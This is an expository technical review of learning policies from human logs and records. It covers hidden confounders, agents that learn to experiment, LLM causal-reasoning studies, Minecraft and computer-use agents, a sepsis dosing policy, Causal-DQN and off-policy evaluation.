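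Real logs may contain both unwanted disturbances and knowledge that only the expert had. Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding*, describe an airline whose pricing experts know about seasonal demand, which the log omits, while fluctuating costs alter the final fares without their knowledge. The learner should take account of demand but ignore the fluctuations. It therefore looks for a policy based on the whole history hₜ, with an earlier part of that history as the instrument:

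E[aₜ − π(hₜ) | hₜ₋ₖ] = 0,

where k is the number of steps after which a disturbance no longer matters.

Shao and colleagues trained their method on 40 simulated recordings of 500 steps each. In the pricing task, ordinary cloning did little better than acting at random, and giving it the history didn't help. The earlier log-only instrument method removed the disturbances but had to assume average demand. The new method came closest to the expert in the pricing task and in three simulated robot tasks. Its advantage shrank as the disturbances lasted longer. When they lasted 20 steps in the pricing task, it did about as well as the earlier method, because history that old is little help in estimating current demand.

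The method requires an upper limit on k, which generally can't be verified from data. It also assumes that disturbances add to the intended action. Shao and co-authors warn that this assumption often fails in healthcare, where hidden variables tend to act in more complicated ways.

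## What agents learn from records that contain experiments

The imitators that went wrong had learned from experts who already knew what to do. Many human records instead show people finding something out. In a forum thread about a broken printer, someone swaps the cable, reports that nothing changed, reinstalls the driver and reports that the printer works. Scientific articles describe the same process more carefully. A model trained on enough of these records might learn how to experiment, and could then run its own trials once deployed. This is the strongest case that an agent can learn about causes from passive data, meaning data it had no part in producing.

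### Imitating someone who experiments

Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, set out the argument for a system of n variables that influence one another in ways the learner doesn't know. In every record, an expert first sets each variable in turn and watches what happens to the others:

do(X₁ = x₁), do(X₂ = x₂), …, do(Xₙ = xₙ)

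After experimenting, the expert uses the results to pick the best action for some goal. The experiments are much the same in every record, so a clone can easily learn to do them and repeat them on a system it has never seen. The clone then has the information it needs to choose the best action. It takes testing to find out whether a network would choose well from unfamiliar results.

The causal hierarchy theorem doesn't rule this out, because the records contain interventions and the clone adds its own. The expert also chooses its trials before it knows how the system works, so a clone that repeats them can't make the same mistake as the models studied by Ortega and colleagues, which treated their own actions as evidence of hidden knowledge.

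The first test used a system of five variables, A to E, and the links between them changed every round. The learner had five trials, in each of which it could set one variable to 4 or −4, and then had to make a particular variable as large as possible. In the training records, D never influenced E, even indirectly, though the two could move together because of a common cause. In the test rounds, D was the strongest influence on E. The clone still earned close to the highest possible reward. Simpler rules, such as repeating the trial that had given the highest E or acting on correlations, matched the expert's choices less often than the clone did.

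This worked only because the clone could intervene after training. When Lampinen and colleagues removed its trials, or let it watch the variables without setting any, it did much worse, even on systems like those in the records.

The clone also did worse when the records were less varied. The original training set allowed 1,277 different patterns of links. With 428 patterns, the clone handled the new link from D to E less well, and with 195 it did poorly. *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (2026) mentions a 2022 study of a different task in which clones and reinforcement-learning agents learned the causal structures they had trained on but failed on new ones.

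The clones could also adapt their experiments to a cue. In a version with ten variables, the cue marked the five that mattered in each round, and the expert tried only those. The clone learned to do the same, even for combinations of five that never occurred in training.

### What explanations add

A harder game put the agent in a room of objects that differed in colour, shape and texture. In each round, the agent earned a reward for picking up the object that was unique in one of these properties, but it wasn't told which property. It had three trials in which it could change an object's features with a magic wand, then a final choice without the wand. During training, the clone also had to predict written explanations of what each trial had shown. Clones trained without this task learned the game much less well.

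In another version, the rewarded object in the training records was always unique in colour, shape and texture at once, so the actions and rewards did not show which property mattered. Clones that had learned to predict explanations about shape later chose the object with the unique shape, and those that had learned explanations about texture chose by texture. The clones relied on the explanations to identify the relevant property but had no way to check them. By analogy, a log could be much more useful if support staff noted why they escalated tickets, but wrong notes could mislead a model just as effectively.

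Lampinen and colleagues also tested Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters trained only to predict text. They turned the object game into text and gave the model four worked examples, in which only two of the three properties ever counted. The model could then solve games in which the third property counted, but only if the examples included explanations or step-by-step reasoning.

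This success depended on carefully chosen examples. The researchers tested ten sets on games with the two familiar properties and used the best one. The expert in the examples always tested colour, then shape, then texture. When the expert stopped as soon as it found the answer, the model did far worse on games where texture mattered. In those examples, the expert never tested texture and never had more than one failed test. Real records may have the same gap, since people often leave out what didn't work.

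All of these experts were programs that experimented flawlessly on small systems without feedback loops. Lampinen and colleagues expect agents that also learn by acting to be more reliable than agents trained only passively.

### How well current agents experiment

Samiei, Yiu and colleagues (2026), in *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists*, compared people and language models on a machine that lights up when the right objects are on it. Two of four objects mattered. Under one rule either was enough, and under the other the machine needed both. Participants could test any combination as often as they liked before naming the objects and the rule. These are the shares who got both right:

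| | Either object is enough | Both objects needed |
|---|---|---|
| People | 48 of 51 (94%) | 34 of 51 (67%) |
| GPT-5 | 24 of 24 (100%) | 22 of 24 (92%) |
| GPT-5 mini | 23 of 24 (96%) | 15 of 24 (63%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 19 of 24 (79%) | 10 of 24 (42%) |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 24 of 24 (100%) | 8 of 24 (33%) |
| o4-mini | 18 of 24 (75%) | 6 of 24 (25%) |
| DeepSeek Chat | 11 of 24 (46%) | 1 of 24 (4%) |

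The second rule is harder because every object fails when tested alone, so the learner has to search through combinations. GPT-5 did better than the average person on both rules, and when it solved the harder one it needed about as many tests as people did (10.4 against 11.2). The paper concludes that even strong models generally remain below the top human performers, but no model could have beaten them because the paper defines them as people who got everything right.

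Another 102 people watched a recording of someone else's tests. Under the harder rule, 45% of them identified the right objects, compared with 69% of those who had run the tests, although both groups saw the same evidence. People seem to learn more from tests that answer their own questions. The study didn't make this comparison for the models.

The best scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose quickly in 2026. The test is a set of puzzle games with no stated rules or goals, so an agent has to find out what its actions do and what counts as winning. It scores 100% only if it finishes every level with no more actions than a human baseline, so careless exploration lowers its score. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the best verified scores as 0.51% in March and 7.78% in July. By November, according to ARC Prize, the foundation that runs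 the test, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 had reached 100%, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon 99% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 98%. Several smaller models released that autumn still scored below 6%.

Much of the gain came from letting agents remember their trials. The July score was low partly because the official test software discarded the model's reasoning after each action, as The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* explains. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the same model's score tripled when it could keep its reasoning and a summary of earlier steps. The later GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% when it could carry forward only its own notes and 99.9% when the software also preserved its reasoning, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on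 96% of levels.

Zeng and colleagues got similar gains by making models work more like scientists. A model had to write the game's rules as a program, test the program against everything the model had seen so far, and plan with it. This raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13% to 95%, although the model also got a second try at games it had done badly on.

Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, was impressed by the model's ability to build such rules but thought the key unknown was how robust that ability is. In the games, the agent sees a new screen after every move, and a bad guess wastes only one action. An agent at the support company might wait days to learn whether a reply had helped, and each failed trial would leave a real customer with a problem.

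### Asking a model to imagine the experiment

Some companies now ask language models to predict how customers would react to a new price or message, without running a trial. *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior* (Gui and Toubia, 2023) mentions a test on 70 US studies in which GPT-4's predicted effects had a correlation of 0.85 with the real ones but were systematically too large. In another test, of 11 behavioural economics experiments, simulations reproduced only about half of the average effects.

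One source of error is that changing one detail in a question can change the model's predictions about other details. Gui and Toubia asked GPT-4o mini about 40 supermarket products at prices from zero to twice the normal price. As the price rose, so did the model's estimates of what the customer had paid last time, the price of a competing product and the number of days until the product expired. A low price therefore suggested a different shop and an older product, much as escalation suggests a hard ticket.

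The customers simulated by the model bought more as the price rose from very low levels, and bought less only at higher prices. In a survey of about 1,000 Americans with randomly chosen prices, purchases fell as prices rose. The model seems to have estimated P(y | x), what people do when a shop charges that price, but the researchers wanted P(y | do(x)), what people do when the researchers set the price. A better model would have the same problem, because the same prompt can express either question and no single answer is right for both.

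Adding details to the prompt helped only up to a point. Describing customer traits such as age and income improved the predictions. But when the prompt for Coca-Cola also gave a competitor's price, the simulated customers bought if and only if Coca-Cola cost no more than its rival, while real shoppers are less attentive. In a test that increased the number of personal traits from 14 to 30, the error first fell and then rose.

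The fix that Gui and Toubia propose is to say in the prompt that the price was drawn at random, and from what range. This reduced the error for every GPT model they tried, by between 1% and more than 60%. They also gave GPT-4o mini extra training on their survey, then tested it on types of product it hadn't trained on. In some versions they mixed in a record of Amazon purchases, which showed only what people bought and never what they declined. The average errors in the predicted share of buyers, in percentage points, were:

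| Extra training | Question doesn't mention random prices | Question mentions them |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.2 | 39.7 |
| Survey, random prices not mentioned | 13.4 | 12.8 |
| Survey, random prices mentioned | 13.0 | 11.3 |
| Survey and Amazon, random prices not mentioned | 23.3 | 12.6 |
| Survey and Amazon, random prices mentioned | 14.5 | 12.0 |

Without extra training, the model did worse than answering 50% every time, which can never be off by more than 50 points. With the new prompt alone, the error was still 40 points, while training on results from a real experiment on other products reduced it to about 13. Mentioning the random prices mattered most when the training data mixed an experiment with ordinary purchases.

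However, some of the improvement may come from a change in the model's role. The original prompt had the model act as a customer, while the new one had it act as an expert in predicting customers.

### Whether passive training can be enough

Judea Pearl argued in 2018 that a system trained only to fit observed data can't get beyond association, whatever it optimises. Others have added that a larger model or more varied data wouldn't change this. Suppose a model trains on logs from two companies that handle the same kinds of tickets, and neither log records difficulty. One is the company from the earlier example, where escalated tickets do 19 points worse than the rest. The other escalates by coin flip, so its escalated tickets do 12.5 points better. With equal numbers of tickets, the combined log shows escalated tickets doing 3.25 points worse, which is wrong for both companies. Logs from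 a thousand more companies of these two types wouldn't help unless the model could tell which type of company each ticket came from.

On this view, such errors appear once the model starts to act. Further training might then correct the pattern that failed but leave others in place.

The main reply is that people often state where their data came from. Keeping track of remarks such as "we assigned patients at random" helps a model predict what comes next, which gives it a reason to treat those results differently. *Active Causal Experimentalist (ACE)* (2026) argues that language models pick up real causal structure from scientific writing because the writers understood it. Most people, including scientists, also learned most of what they know about causes by reading. Defenders of pretraining therefore expect that a huge amount of text plus a little practice will be enough. Sceptics answer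 that people read with an understanding they gained as small children, by dropping things and seeing what happened.

The experiments partly support both sides. Chinchilla learned to experiment from text alone, but only in a simple game and with well-chosen examples. GPT-4o mini made better use of survey data when it was told the prices were random, but it didn't assume this by itself. The ARC-AGI-3 scores can't settle the disagreement, because developers train current agents both on human text and by reinforcement learning on the agents' own attempts. Both sides can accept that an agent must be able to try things out when it faces a system whose workings nobody has recorded, but they disagree about how much practice it needs first.

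David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, want practice to become the main source of learning (*Welcome to the Era of Experience*, 2025). They argue that an agent trained on human thought inherits human errors. An agent trained on the ideas of a thousand years ago might have explained physics in religious terms, and only contact with the world could have corrected it. They also object to rewards based on an expert's opinion of an action before anyone has seen its consequences, because the agent then can't discover a strategy that the expert underrates. They would rather reward an AI language tutor for its students' exam results. They also want agents to learn to predict what their own actions cause.

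Silver and Sutton's best example is AlphaProof, which began with about 100,000 human proofs in mathematics and then generated 100 million more by working with a program that checks them. It supports learning from experience, though they say that learning from experience and using human data are not opposites. The proof checker also gives a clear result for every attempt, and a failed attempt hurts nobody. They acknowledge that earlier agents of this kind mastered simulations but did not move on to open-ended problems in the real world.

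Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, is now trying to do without human data altogether, according to *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, a page by Sequoia Capital, one of its investors. *Agent Learning via Early Experience* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) takes a middle course, in which agents explore and learn from the situations that follow their own actions, without needing a reward.

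## Policies learned from human records and then tried

A recording of someone playing a video game can contain nearly everything the player saw. A recording of office work usually contains less, and a hospital record much less. Researchers have trained policies on all three. They could test the game and office policies by running them and counting the successes, but they estimated the results of the best-known medical policy from more hospital records.

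### Diamonds in Minecraft

To get a diamond in the video game Minecraft, a player has to gather wood, make tools, use them to mine stone and then iron, and dig deep underground with an iron pickaxe. Experienced players need about 20 minutes, or 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, trained an agent called Dreamer 4 to do this without ever letting it practise in the game. Its log was 2,541 hours of play by contractors, with the screen and every action recorded 20 times a second. The training had three stages:

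1. A network called a world model learned to predict the next video frames from the previous frames and the player's actions.
2. The network also learned to copy what players did when they pursued one of 20 tasks, and to predict when a task would succeed.
3. The agent practised inside the world model, which generated the consequences of its actions. It learned to get more predicted reward, with a penalty for straying far from the cloned policy.

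The world model serves as the g-formula's term P(z₂ | z₁, x₁), which describes how situations develop after each action. It can learn this correctly only if players had no relevant reasons for their actions beyond the information it receives. Screen recordings nearly meet this condition, but the model uses only the last 9.6 seconds. If players dig left because they saw iron there a minute earlier, the model could learn that digging left tends to uncover iron.

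Hafner and his co-authors took two precautions against errors of this kind. They hid the current task from the part of the network that predicts what happens next, because it could otherwise have learned to predict diamonds whenever the task was to find them, whatever the player did. They also trained the predictions only on randomly chosen stretches of play. The cloning stage used clips in which players completed a task, but a world model trained on those clips would have predicted success too often, because they showed few failures.

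They then ran the agent in 1,000 real 60-minute games, each starting in a random world with no equipment. It made a stone pickaxe in more than 90% of them and an iron pickaxe in 29%, and found diamonds in seven games (0.7%). The best clone built on an existing vision-language model, Google's Gemma 3, made an iron pickaxe in 11%. An older clone from OpenAI, trained on 270,000 hours of YouTube videos, made sticks in 53% of its games and rarely got further.

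The gap between 29% and 11% comes partly from learning to predict the game and partly from practice in the world model. Even without practice, a clone that started from the world model did better than the one built on Gemma 3. Practice then raised the success rates further, most of all for the hardest items, and the agent reached them faster.

Hafner and colleagues also tested the world model's predictions by having a person play inside it. The person could do things that no recorded player had done at that point, so this tested do(x) and not just how well the model continued a recording. The player completed 14 of 16 tasks, such as building a wall or riding a boat, compared with five in the best earlier model. After the player placed a few blocks, the earlier model would add large structures that nobody had built. It may have treated the blocks as a sign of what builders usually do next,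 much as the models studied by Ortega and colleagues treated their own actions as evidence.

Even Dreamer 4's world model sometimes changed the items in the player's inventory for no reason. The success of Dreamer 4's policy in the real game therefore shows that the policy works, but not that the model correctly predicts the effects of every action. Similarly, a policy that escalates every ticket at the support company would solve 72.5% of them whether its developer believes that escalation adds 12.5 percentage points or 50.

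The world model needed surprisingly few recorded actions. When trained on all the videos but with actions for only 100 hours of them, it achieved 85% or 100% of the accuracy gain from the full set of actions, depending on the measure of image similarity. In another test, it had actions only for the game's ordinary landscape, but it still predicted the consequences of actions fairly well in two other regions, where it had only videos.

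Agents can also find diamonds without human records. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) describes an earlier version, Dreamer 3, that learned entirely from its own play. Every agent in that experiment found diamonds within 100 million steps, though a physical robot could hardly practise that much.

### Agents that use computers

Screen recordings also show most of what people see when they work on a computer, but not why they are doing the work. In *OpenCUA*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) therefore had people describe the goal of each task they recorded. They collected 22,625 tasks on Windows, macOS and Ubuntu, averaging 18.6 steps each. Ordinary logs of employees' clicks, like the one Meta planned, would not necessarily include descriptions of goals.

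The recordings contained a misleading cue, like the dashboard brake light. Just before a click, the mouse pointer is already on the right button, so a model could learn to click wherever the pointer is. The researchers therefore paired each click with an image from before the pointer began to move.

A model trained by plain cloning on the recorded screens and actions completed only 4.4% of the tasks in OSWorld, which tests agents on everyday work in real desktop programs. Wang and his co-authors then had another language model write out the reasoning behind each step. This second model compared the screens before and after each action and marked mistakes, which they left out of the training. With this reasoning and other improvements, their largest model, OpenCUA-72B, completed 45.0% of the tasks without any practice of its own.

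The written reasoning helped, but the language model was given the action each person had taken and generated a plausible reason for it, so the reasoning isn't a record of what people were thinking. If someone clicked "approve" because of a phone call, the model would have to base the reason on what was on the screen, and the agent could learn to approve similar requests without a call.

According to *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation* (2026), cloning works well for short tasks but often struggles with long ones, where mistakes compound and the agent has to recover from them. Developers therefore now usually let agents practise after they have learned from recordings. *EvoCUA* (2026) measured what this added to OpenCUA-72B on OSWorld:

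| Stage of training | Gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Demonstrations generated by other models | 2.14 |
| Learning from the agent's own successful attempts | 3.69 |
| Comparing its failures with successes | 3.02 |
| Another round of the previous two stages | 1.82 |

The last three stages, which used the agent's own attempts, added 8.5 points. In a separate experiment, three rounds of learning only from the agent's successful attempts added 8.1 points.

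*EvoCUA* compares a failed attempt with a successful one and finds the first step where they took different actions in equivalent situations. The agent then learns to prefer the action from the successful attempt. This comes closer to isolating the effect of an action than comparing whole tasks does. But one pair of attempts can still mislead, because, as the paper notes, delays or small changes in how the screen loads can make the same actions lead to different results.

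*Qwen-CUA* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team and XLANG Lab, reports that its agent scored 86.2% on OSWorld-Verified, a later version of the same test. On the newer OSWorld 2.0, whose tasks are much longer, the agent fully completed only 18.5%. It first learned from recordings of people, including experts using specialised design software, and from demonstrations by other models. It then practised on tasks from a pool of about 40,000 that a program could check. Before each round of practice, the developers ran the agent on every task eight times and kept the tasks it had completed at least once but not every time, since it would learn little from the rest.

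The final round of practice raised the agent's score on a separate set of tasks from 73.4% to 77.0%. This slightly overstates the benefit of practice, because the developers chose the version of the agent that did best on those same tasks. The result also doesn't show that human recordings were responsible for the initial 73.4%, because the agent had already been through several rounds of training, and after each one the developers used its failures to decide which new demonstrations to collect.

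An agent can also score well overall while choosing some actions poorly. On a test of work with personal files and accounts, the agent scored 58.7% with a mouse and keyboard. When the developers also let it type commands directly to the operating system, it needed fewer steps but its score fell to 55.1%. The extra option can't have made the tasks harder, since the agent could have ignored it. The developers concluded that the agent had not fully learned when to use the commands.

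Another approach uses far more recordings and no written reasoning. Standard Intelligence's *The First Fully General Computer Action Model* describes a collection of 11 million hours of screen video, mostly without any record of what people typed or clicked. The company trained one model to work out the missing actions, using 40,000 hours of contractors' recordings, and then trained a second model, FDM-1, to predict the next action. The first model can look ahead in the video, which it often needs to do. For example, nothing on the screen shows that someone has copied text until they paste it.

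Standard Intelligence ran FDM-1 on live virtual computers, with 5,000 attempts per task for each version. For tasks that mainly involved the mouse, training on the automatically labelled videos worked better than training on the contractors' recordings, but typing improved more slowly, probably because of labelling errors. The company reports no OSWorld score and no training by reinforcement learning, so FDM-1 is hard to compare with the other agents. *VideoAgentTrek* (2025) used a similar method to turn 39,000 tutorial videos into about 1.5 million training steps, which improved an agent that also learned from human demonstrations.

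None of these projects measured how much hidden confounders reduced the agents' scores. Many failures have simpler causes. *CUA-Suite* (2026), which includes 55 hours of continuous recordings of experts at work, found that the main difficulty for current models was locating the right spot on the screen. The tests also suit agents trained on recordings, because each task comes with written instructions and a program that checks the result. In an ordinary office, an employee may know things that such instructions and programs leave out. Widespread use of a cloned policy could also turn one laboratory's quirks into a standard, as *A Systematic Study of Behavioral Cloning for Scientific Data Annotation* (2026) warns.

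### Doses for patients with sepsis

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to an infection. Doctors treat it with antibiotics, fluids and vasopressors, which are drugs that raise blood pressure, but they often disagree about the doses of the last two. *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis in intensive care* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2018) used reinforcement learning to learn a better dosing policy from hospital records.

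The researchers described each patient by 48 variables, such as blood pressure and age, and updated these every four hours for up to 72 hours. They grouped these descriptions into 750 types of situation and the doses into 25 combinations. The reward depended on whether the patient survived. They trained 500 candidate models on records from one American hospital, chose one, and evaluated it on records from many others.

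Nobody received the recommended doses as part of the study. The researchers estimated the policy's value by importance weighting, which gives more weight to patients whose doctors acted as the policy would have. The estimated value was higher than that of the doctors' own decisions. Mortality was also lowest among patients whose doses matched the recommendations.

That pattern can appear even if the recommendations are bad, because doctors give more treatment to sicker patients. Suppose 900 patients with mild sepsis get a low dose and 5% of them die, while 100 with severe sepsis get a high dose and 40% die. If a policy recommended the low dose for everyone, mortality would be 5% where doctors "followed" it and 40% where they didn't, even if every patient with severe sepsis would have died without the high dose.

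Importance weighting corrects for differences in severity only if the record contains them. A doctor may notice that a patient is confused or has blotchy skin, or may hear from a nurse that the patient is getting worse. Some of this may be missing from the 48 variables. Sorting patients into 750 types discards more information, since two patients of the same type can differ in ways that their doctors took into account. And if each record covers four hours, it can be unclear whether blood pressure fell before or after a doctor changed the dose.

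Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, including Komorowski, raised both hidden confounders and the shortage of matching records in *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare* (2019). The studies of insurance claims mostly compared one choice of drug with another, but this policy chooses doses up to 18 times for each patient. If doctors had a 70% chance of agreeing with it at each step, independently of the other steps, only 0.16% (0.7¹⁸) of full-length records would match throughout. That would be about 130 of the roughly 79,000 hospital stays in the evaluation data.

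Festor and colleagues (2022) later defined four kinds of hazardous decision in the treatment of sepsis and checked how often the policy and the doctors made them. The policy made fewer decisions of three of these kinds, and the difference in the fourth could have been due to chance. This is reassuring about obvious mistakes, but the study again used existing records, so it couldn't show whether more patients would survive under the policy.

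For now, the sepsis work shows how to turn hospital records into a detailed policy. Its evidence that the policy is better than doctors comes from tens of thousands of patients, but is still much weaker than the evidence for the Minecraft agent. The agent collected seven diamonds in the real game, which is direct evidence of what it can do. The sepsis policy's performance was estimated from records, and that estimate depends on assumptions about why doctors chose each dose.

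### Learning from a player who sees more

In *Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Zhang and Bareinboim added the worst-case training described earlier to the deep Q-network (DQN), a well-known method for learning to play video games.

A DQN estimates Q(s, x), the total future reward for taking action x in situation s and then acting as well as possible. Later rewards usually count slightly less, by a factor γ per step. The ordinary method adds the value of the next situation to the recorded reward and treats the sum as what the action achieves. That sum is misleading if the recorded player chose the action for hidden reasons that also affected what came next.

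The new method, called Causal-DQN, uses the record only for the share of cases in which the player took the action:

Q(s, x) = P(x | s) × (r + γ × V) + (1 − P(x | s)) × (a + γ × Vₘᵢₙ)

Here r is the average recorded reward after action x in situation s, and V is the average value of the situations that followed. For the remaining cases, the method assumes the lowest possible reward, a, and a move to the worst possible situation, with value Vₘᵢₙ. This is the lower end of Manski's range, applied at every step. Li and his co-authors prove that repeating the calculation leads to a single answer that never exceeds the true value of the best policy, provided every action sometimes occurs in every situation.

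A guarantee of this kind doesn't always lead to a good choice. When the ticket log omits difficulty, the worst case is 29.5% of tickets solved if every ticket is escalated and 39% if none are, so the learner would never escalate. It would solve 60% of tickets, which is more than the guaranteed 39% but fewer than the staff, or even a clone that escalates at random, would solve.

The researchers tested the method on 12 Atari games. The recorded player was a trained program that saw the whole screen, while the learners saw the same games with parts covered. In Pong, a simple version of table tennis, the learners couldn't see the opponent. The recorded player tended to hit the ball towards the centre only when the opponent was stuck in a corner, so central shots looked better in the log than they were.

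They compared Causal-DQN with ordinary DQNs that learned from the same player or from their own attempts, all with the same parts of the screen covered. These are average scores after a million steps:

| Game | Hidden from the learner | Recorded player | DQN, player's records | DQN, own attempts | Causal-DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | Opponent, score | 20.8 | −20.8 | −20.8 | 21.0 |
| Boxing | Right half of the ring, score, time | 89.0 | −9.8 | −0.6 | 71.5 |
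| Gopher | Gopher's tunnel, score | 5,481 | 752 | 289 | 7,327 |
| Breakout | Score, lives left | 219 | 1.2 | 2.2 | 131 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | Score, lives left | 2,317 | 882 | 1,192 | 1,748 |
| Average of all 12 (random play = 0, recorded player = 1) | | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 1.04 |

Causal-DQN beat the recorded player in seven of the 12 games, although it could see less. In Gopher, where the player has to protect carrots from a burrowing animal, the recorded player followed the animal's movements underground. Causal-DQN couldn't see the animal there, so it waited near the centre and moved only when the animal was about to come up, which worked better than following it.

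These improvements are large, but correcting for confounders may not explain all of them. In six of the games, the researchers hid only displays such as the score and the number of lives, which they didn't consider important for playing well. Something that hardly affects the outcome can't cause much confounding, yet the ordinary DQN trained on the player's records failed in those games too. The DQN that learned from its own attempts had no hidden confounder and did almost as badly. According to the paper, it usually began to improve only after three million steps.

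Part of the gain more likely comes from Causal-DQN staying close to what the recorded player did. Suppose two moves both led to a total reward of 10 whenever the player made them, and the worst possible result is 0. If the player made the first move 90% of the time and the second 10%, Causal-DQN values them at 9 and 1. Giving rare moves lower values also helps with an ordinary problem in learning from logs, where a learner can overestimate moves the player rarely made and never discover the error. A comparison with a clone would show how much of the gain comes from staying close to the player, but the paper compares Causal-DQN only with other DQNs.

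The data also differed in two ways from a log of someone else's choices. The detailed version of the algorithm in the paper's appendix sometimes replaces the player's action with a random one, which amounts to a small experiment. The learner also kept receiving new records from the player during training, which would not be possible for a company with only an old log.

When the researchers switched to recordings of a stronger player, Causal-DQN improved in seven games but got worse in four. It averaged 0.55 on a scale where the new player scored 1. It lost at Boxing, scoring −17, because the recorded player fought in the right half of the ring, which Causal-DQN couldn't see. When they covered the left half instead, it reached the maximum score of 100. Assuming the worst can protect a learner from false conclusions, but the log still has to contain examples of good play in situations the learner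 can recognise.

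## How to check a policy learned from logs

A developer can train many policies from one log and then has to pick one. In *Adaptive Policy Selection and Fine-Tuning*, Bozkurt, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained 16 policies per log, using four learning algorithms with four settings each. Repeating the training with different random numbers could change the results considerably. If the developer also tries three ways of estimating each policy's value, there are 48 estimates to choose from. Choosing among them is a specification search like those Leamer complained about, and the policy that looks best may do so only by chance.

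Suppose 16 policies for the support company all solve 70% of tickets, and each estimate has an independent standard error of 3 points. On average, the highest estimate will be about 75%. The developer can avoid this exaggeration by choosing a policy using one part of the log and estimating its value on another. But a hidden confounder biases both parts in the same way, so splitting the log doesn't remove that bias.

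According to *A Clean Slate for Offline RL* (Jackson, Berdica and colleagues, 2025), researchers who train policies on fixed logs have often chosen their settings by running many policies in the task itself, without reporting these searches. The published scores therefore partly reflect how much tuning each team did.

### How well a log can rank policies

In *Benchmarks for Deep Off-Policy Evaluation*, Fu, Norouzi and colleagues (2021) tested whether estimates from logs ranked policies correctly. Their benchmark, DOPE, has simulated tasks, such as walking or opening a door with a robot hand, and 10 to 96 policies for each task. They found each policy's true value by running it at least 1,000 times.

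In the easier half of the benchmark, the logs covered a wide range of behaviour and the policies had learned from those same logs. The rank correlation between estimated and true values was 0.69, where 1 would be a perfect ranking. The correlation was only 0.25 in the harder half, which was closer to practical conditions. None of the eight estimators was reliable throughout. Importance weighting did poorly in the easier half, but in the harder half it ranked policies better than the method with the smallest errors. The estimators' performance also depended heavily on the choice of log. The benchmark wasn't designed to include hidden confounders, which would probably make the rankings worse.

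Choosing the estimator is difficult too, because a log doesn't contain the value of a policy that nobody followed. Many estimators predict a value for each situation and action, and these predictions should be consistent from one step to the next, after allowing for rewards. But van der Laan, Syrgkanis and Kallus (2026) explain in *Model Selection for Off-Policy Evaluation via Bellman Tournaments* that the estimator with the most consistent predictions can be the wrong choice when chance affects what happens next.

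For example, suppose that after the first reply, half of all tickets turn out to be simple and always get solved, while the rest never get solved. The correct prediction is 50% at first, then 100% or 0%. Its squared errors are 0.25 for the first step and 0 for the second. A wrong estimator that predicts 50%, then 75% or 25%, has a squared error of 0.0625 at each step, so its total is half as large.

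Van der Laan and his co-authors instead compare the candidates in pairs. For candidates i and j, they average this product over held-out steps:

(Qᵢ − Qⱼ) × (Qᵢ − r − γ × Qᵢ′)

Here Qᵢ and Qⱼ are the two predictions for the current situation and action, r is the reward, γ is the discount per step, and Qᵢ′ is candidate i's prediction for the next situation if the policy takes over. Averaging cancels out random jumps but not systematic errors. In the example, the average is zero for the correct predictions and positive for the wrong ones. The method subtracts a penalty that grows with the difference between the candidates, then picks the candidate whose worst score is lowest. It was often more accurate than a similar 2025 method on a simulated hopping robot, and about as accurate on DOPE.

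This method still assumes that the recorded situation includes everything relevant. If the ticket log omits difficulty, the best-fitting predictions are still 59% for escalated tickets and 78% for the rest.

### Trying a few policies for real

The best algorithm can depend on how many policies the developer can run. Kurenkov and Kolesnikov (2021), in *Showing Your Offline Reinforcement Learning Work*, calculated how scores for the hopping robot changed with that number. With one randomly chosen policy, cloning scored 1,794 on average and CQL, a cautious form of offline reinforcement learning, scored 1,773. When the developer could run 30 policies and keep the best, CQL reached 2,832, while the best of the three cloned policies scored 2,179. Cloning was also competitive in simulated finance and energy management when few policies could be tried, so it is a sensible default for a developer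 who can try only one.

A few trials can also favour the wrong policy. Jackson and colleagues simulated developers who ran one policy at a time and saw a single noisy score after each run. Some policies had a lower average score than their rivals but a higher best score, so one lucky run could put them ahead. For a while, running more trials made the choice worse.

Recent work mostly uses the log to shortlist policies. *NFQ2.0* (2025), a study of balancing a pole on a cart, reports that a log was enough to learn good policies but not to identify the best one or when to stop training. Bozkurt and colleagues found that estimates of a policy's value from logs could be far off but often correlated with the true values. They use the estimates only to decide which policies to try first, then run a limited number of real trials on whichever policy looks most promising, training it further as they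 go. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026), a study of learning bus control from historical records, suggests running a few selected policies in daily service and keeping the best.

### Checks on the log

Before running a policy on real cases, a developer can look for signs that the log is misleading. Researchers have tried some of these checks on agents, but others come from economics and would apply to agents only by analogy:

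| Check | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Record what people saw and why they acted | Simulated agents fail without the information; the value of written reasons is mostly an analogy |
| Measure overlap over whole tasks | Tested on simulated agents |
| Run placebo tests | Analogy with job training |
| Compare logs from different groups | Analogy with job training |
| Ask how strong a confounder would reverse the choice | Analogy, though researchers have tested worst-case training on games |
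| Test the method where the answer is known | Used for policies that choose ads and recommendations |
| Add a small experiment | Tested on simulated agents and on job-training data |

The support company has to start by recording why each action was chosen, because nobody can reliably reconstruct the reasons later. It could save the screen as it was just before each action, note any phone call or chat that influenced the choice, and ask staff for a short reason. If a program chose the action, the company should save all the program's inputs and the probability it gave each action.

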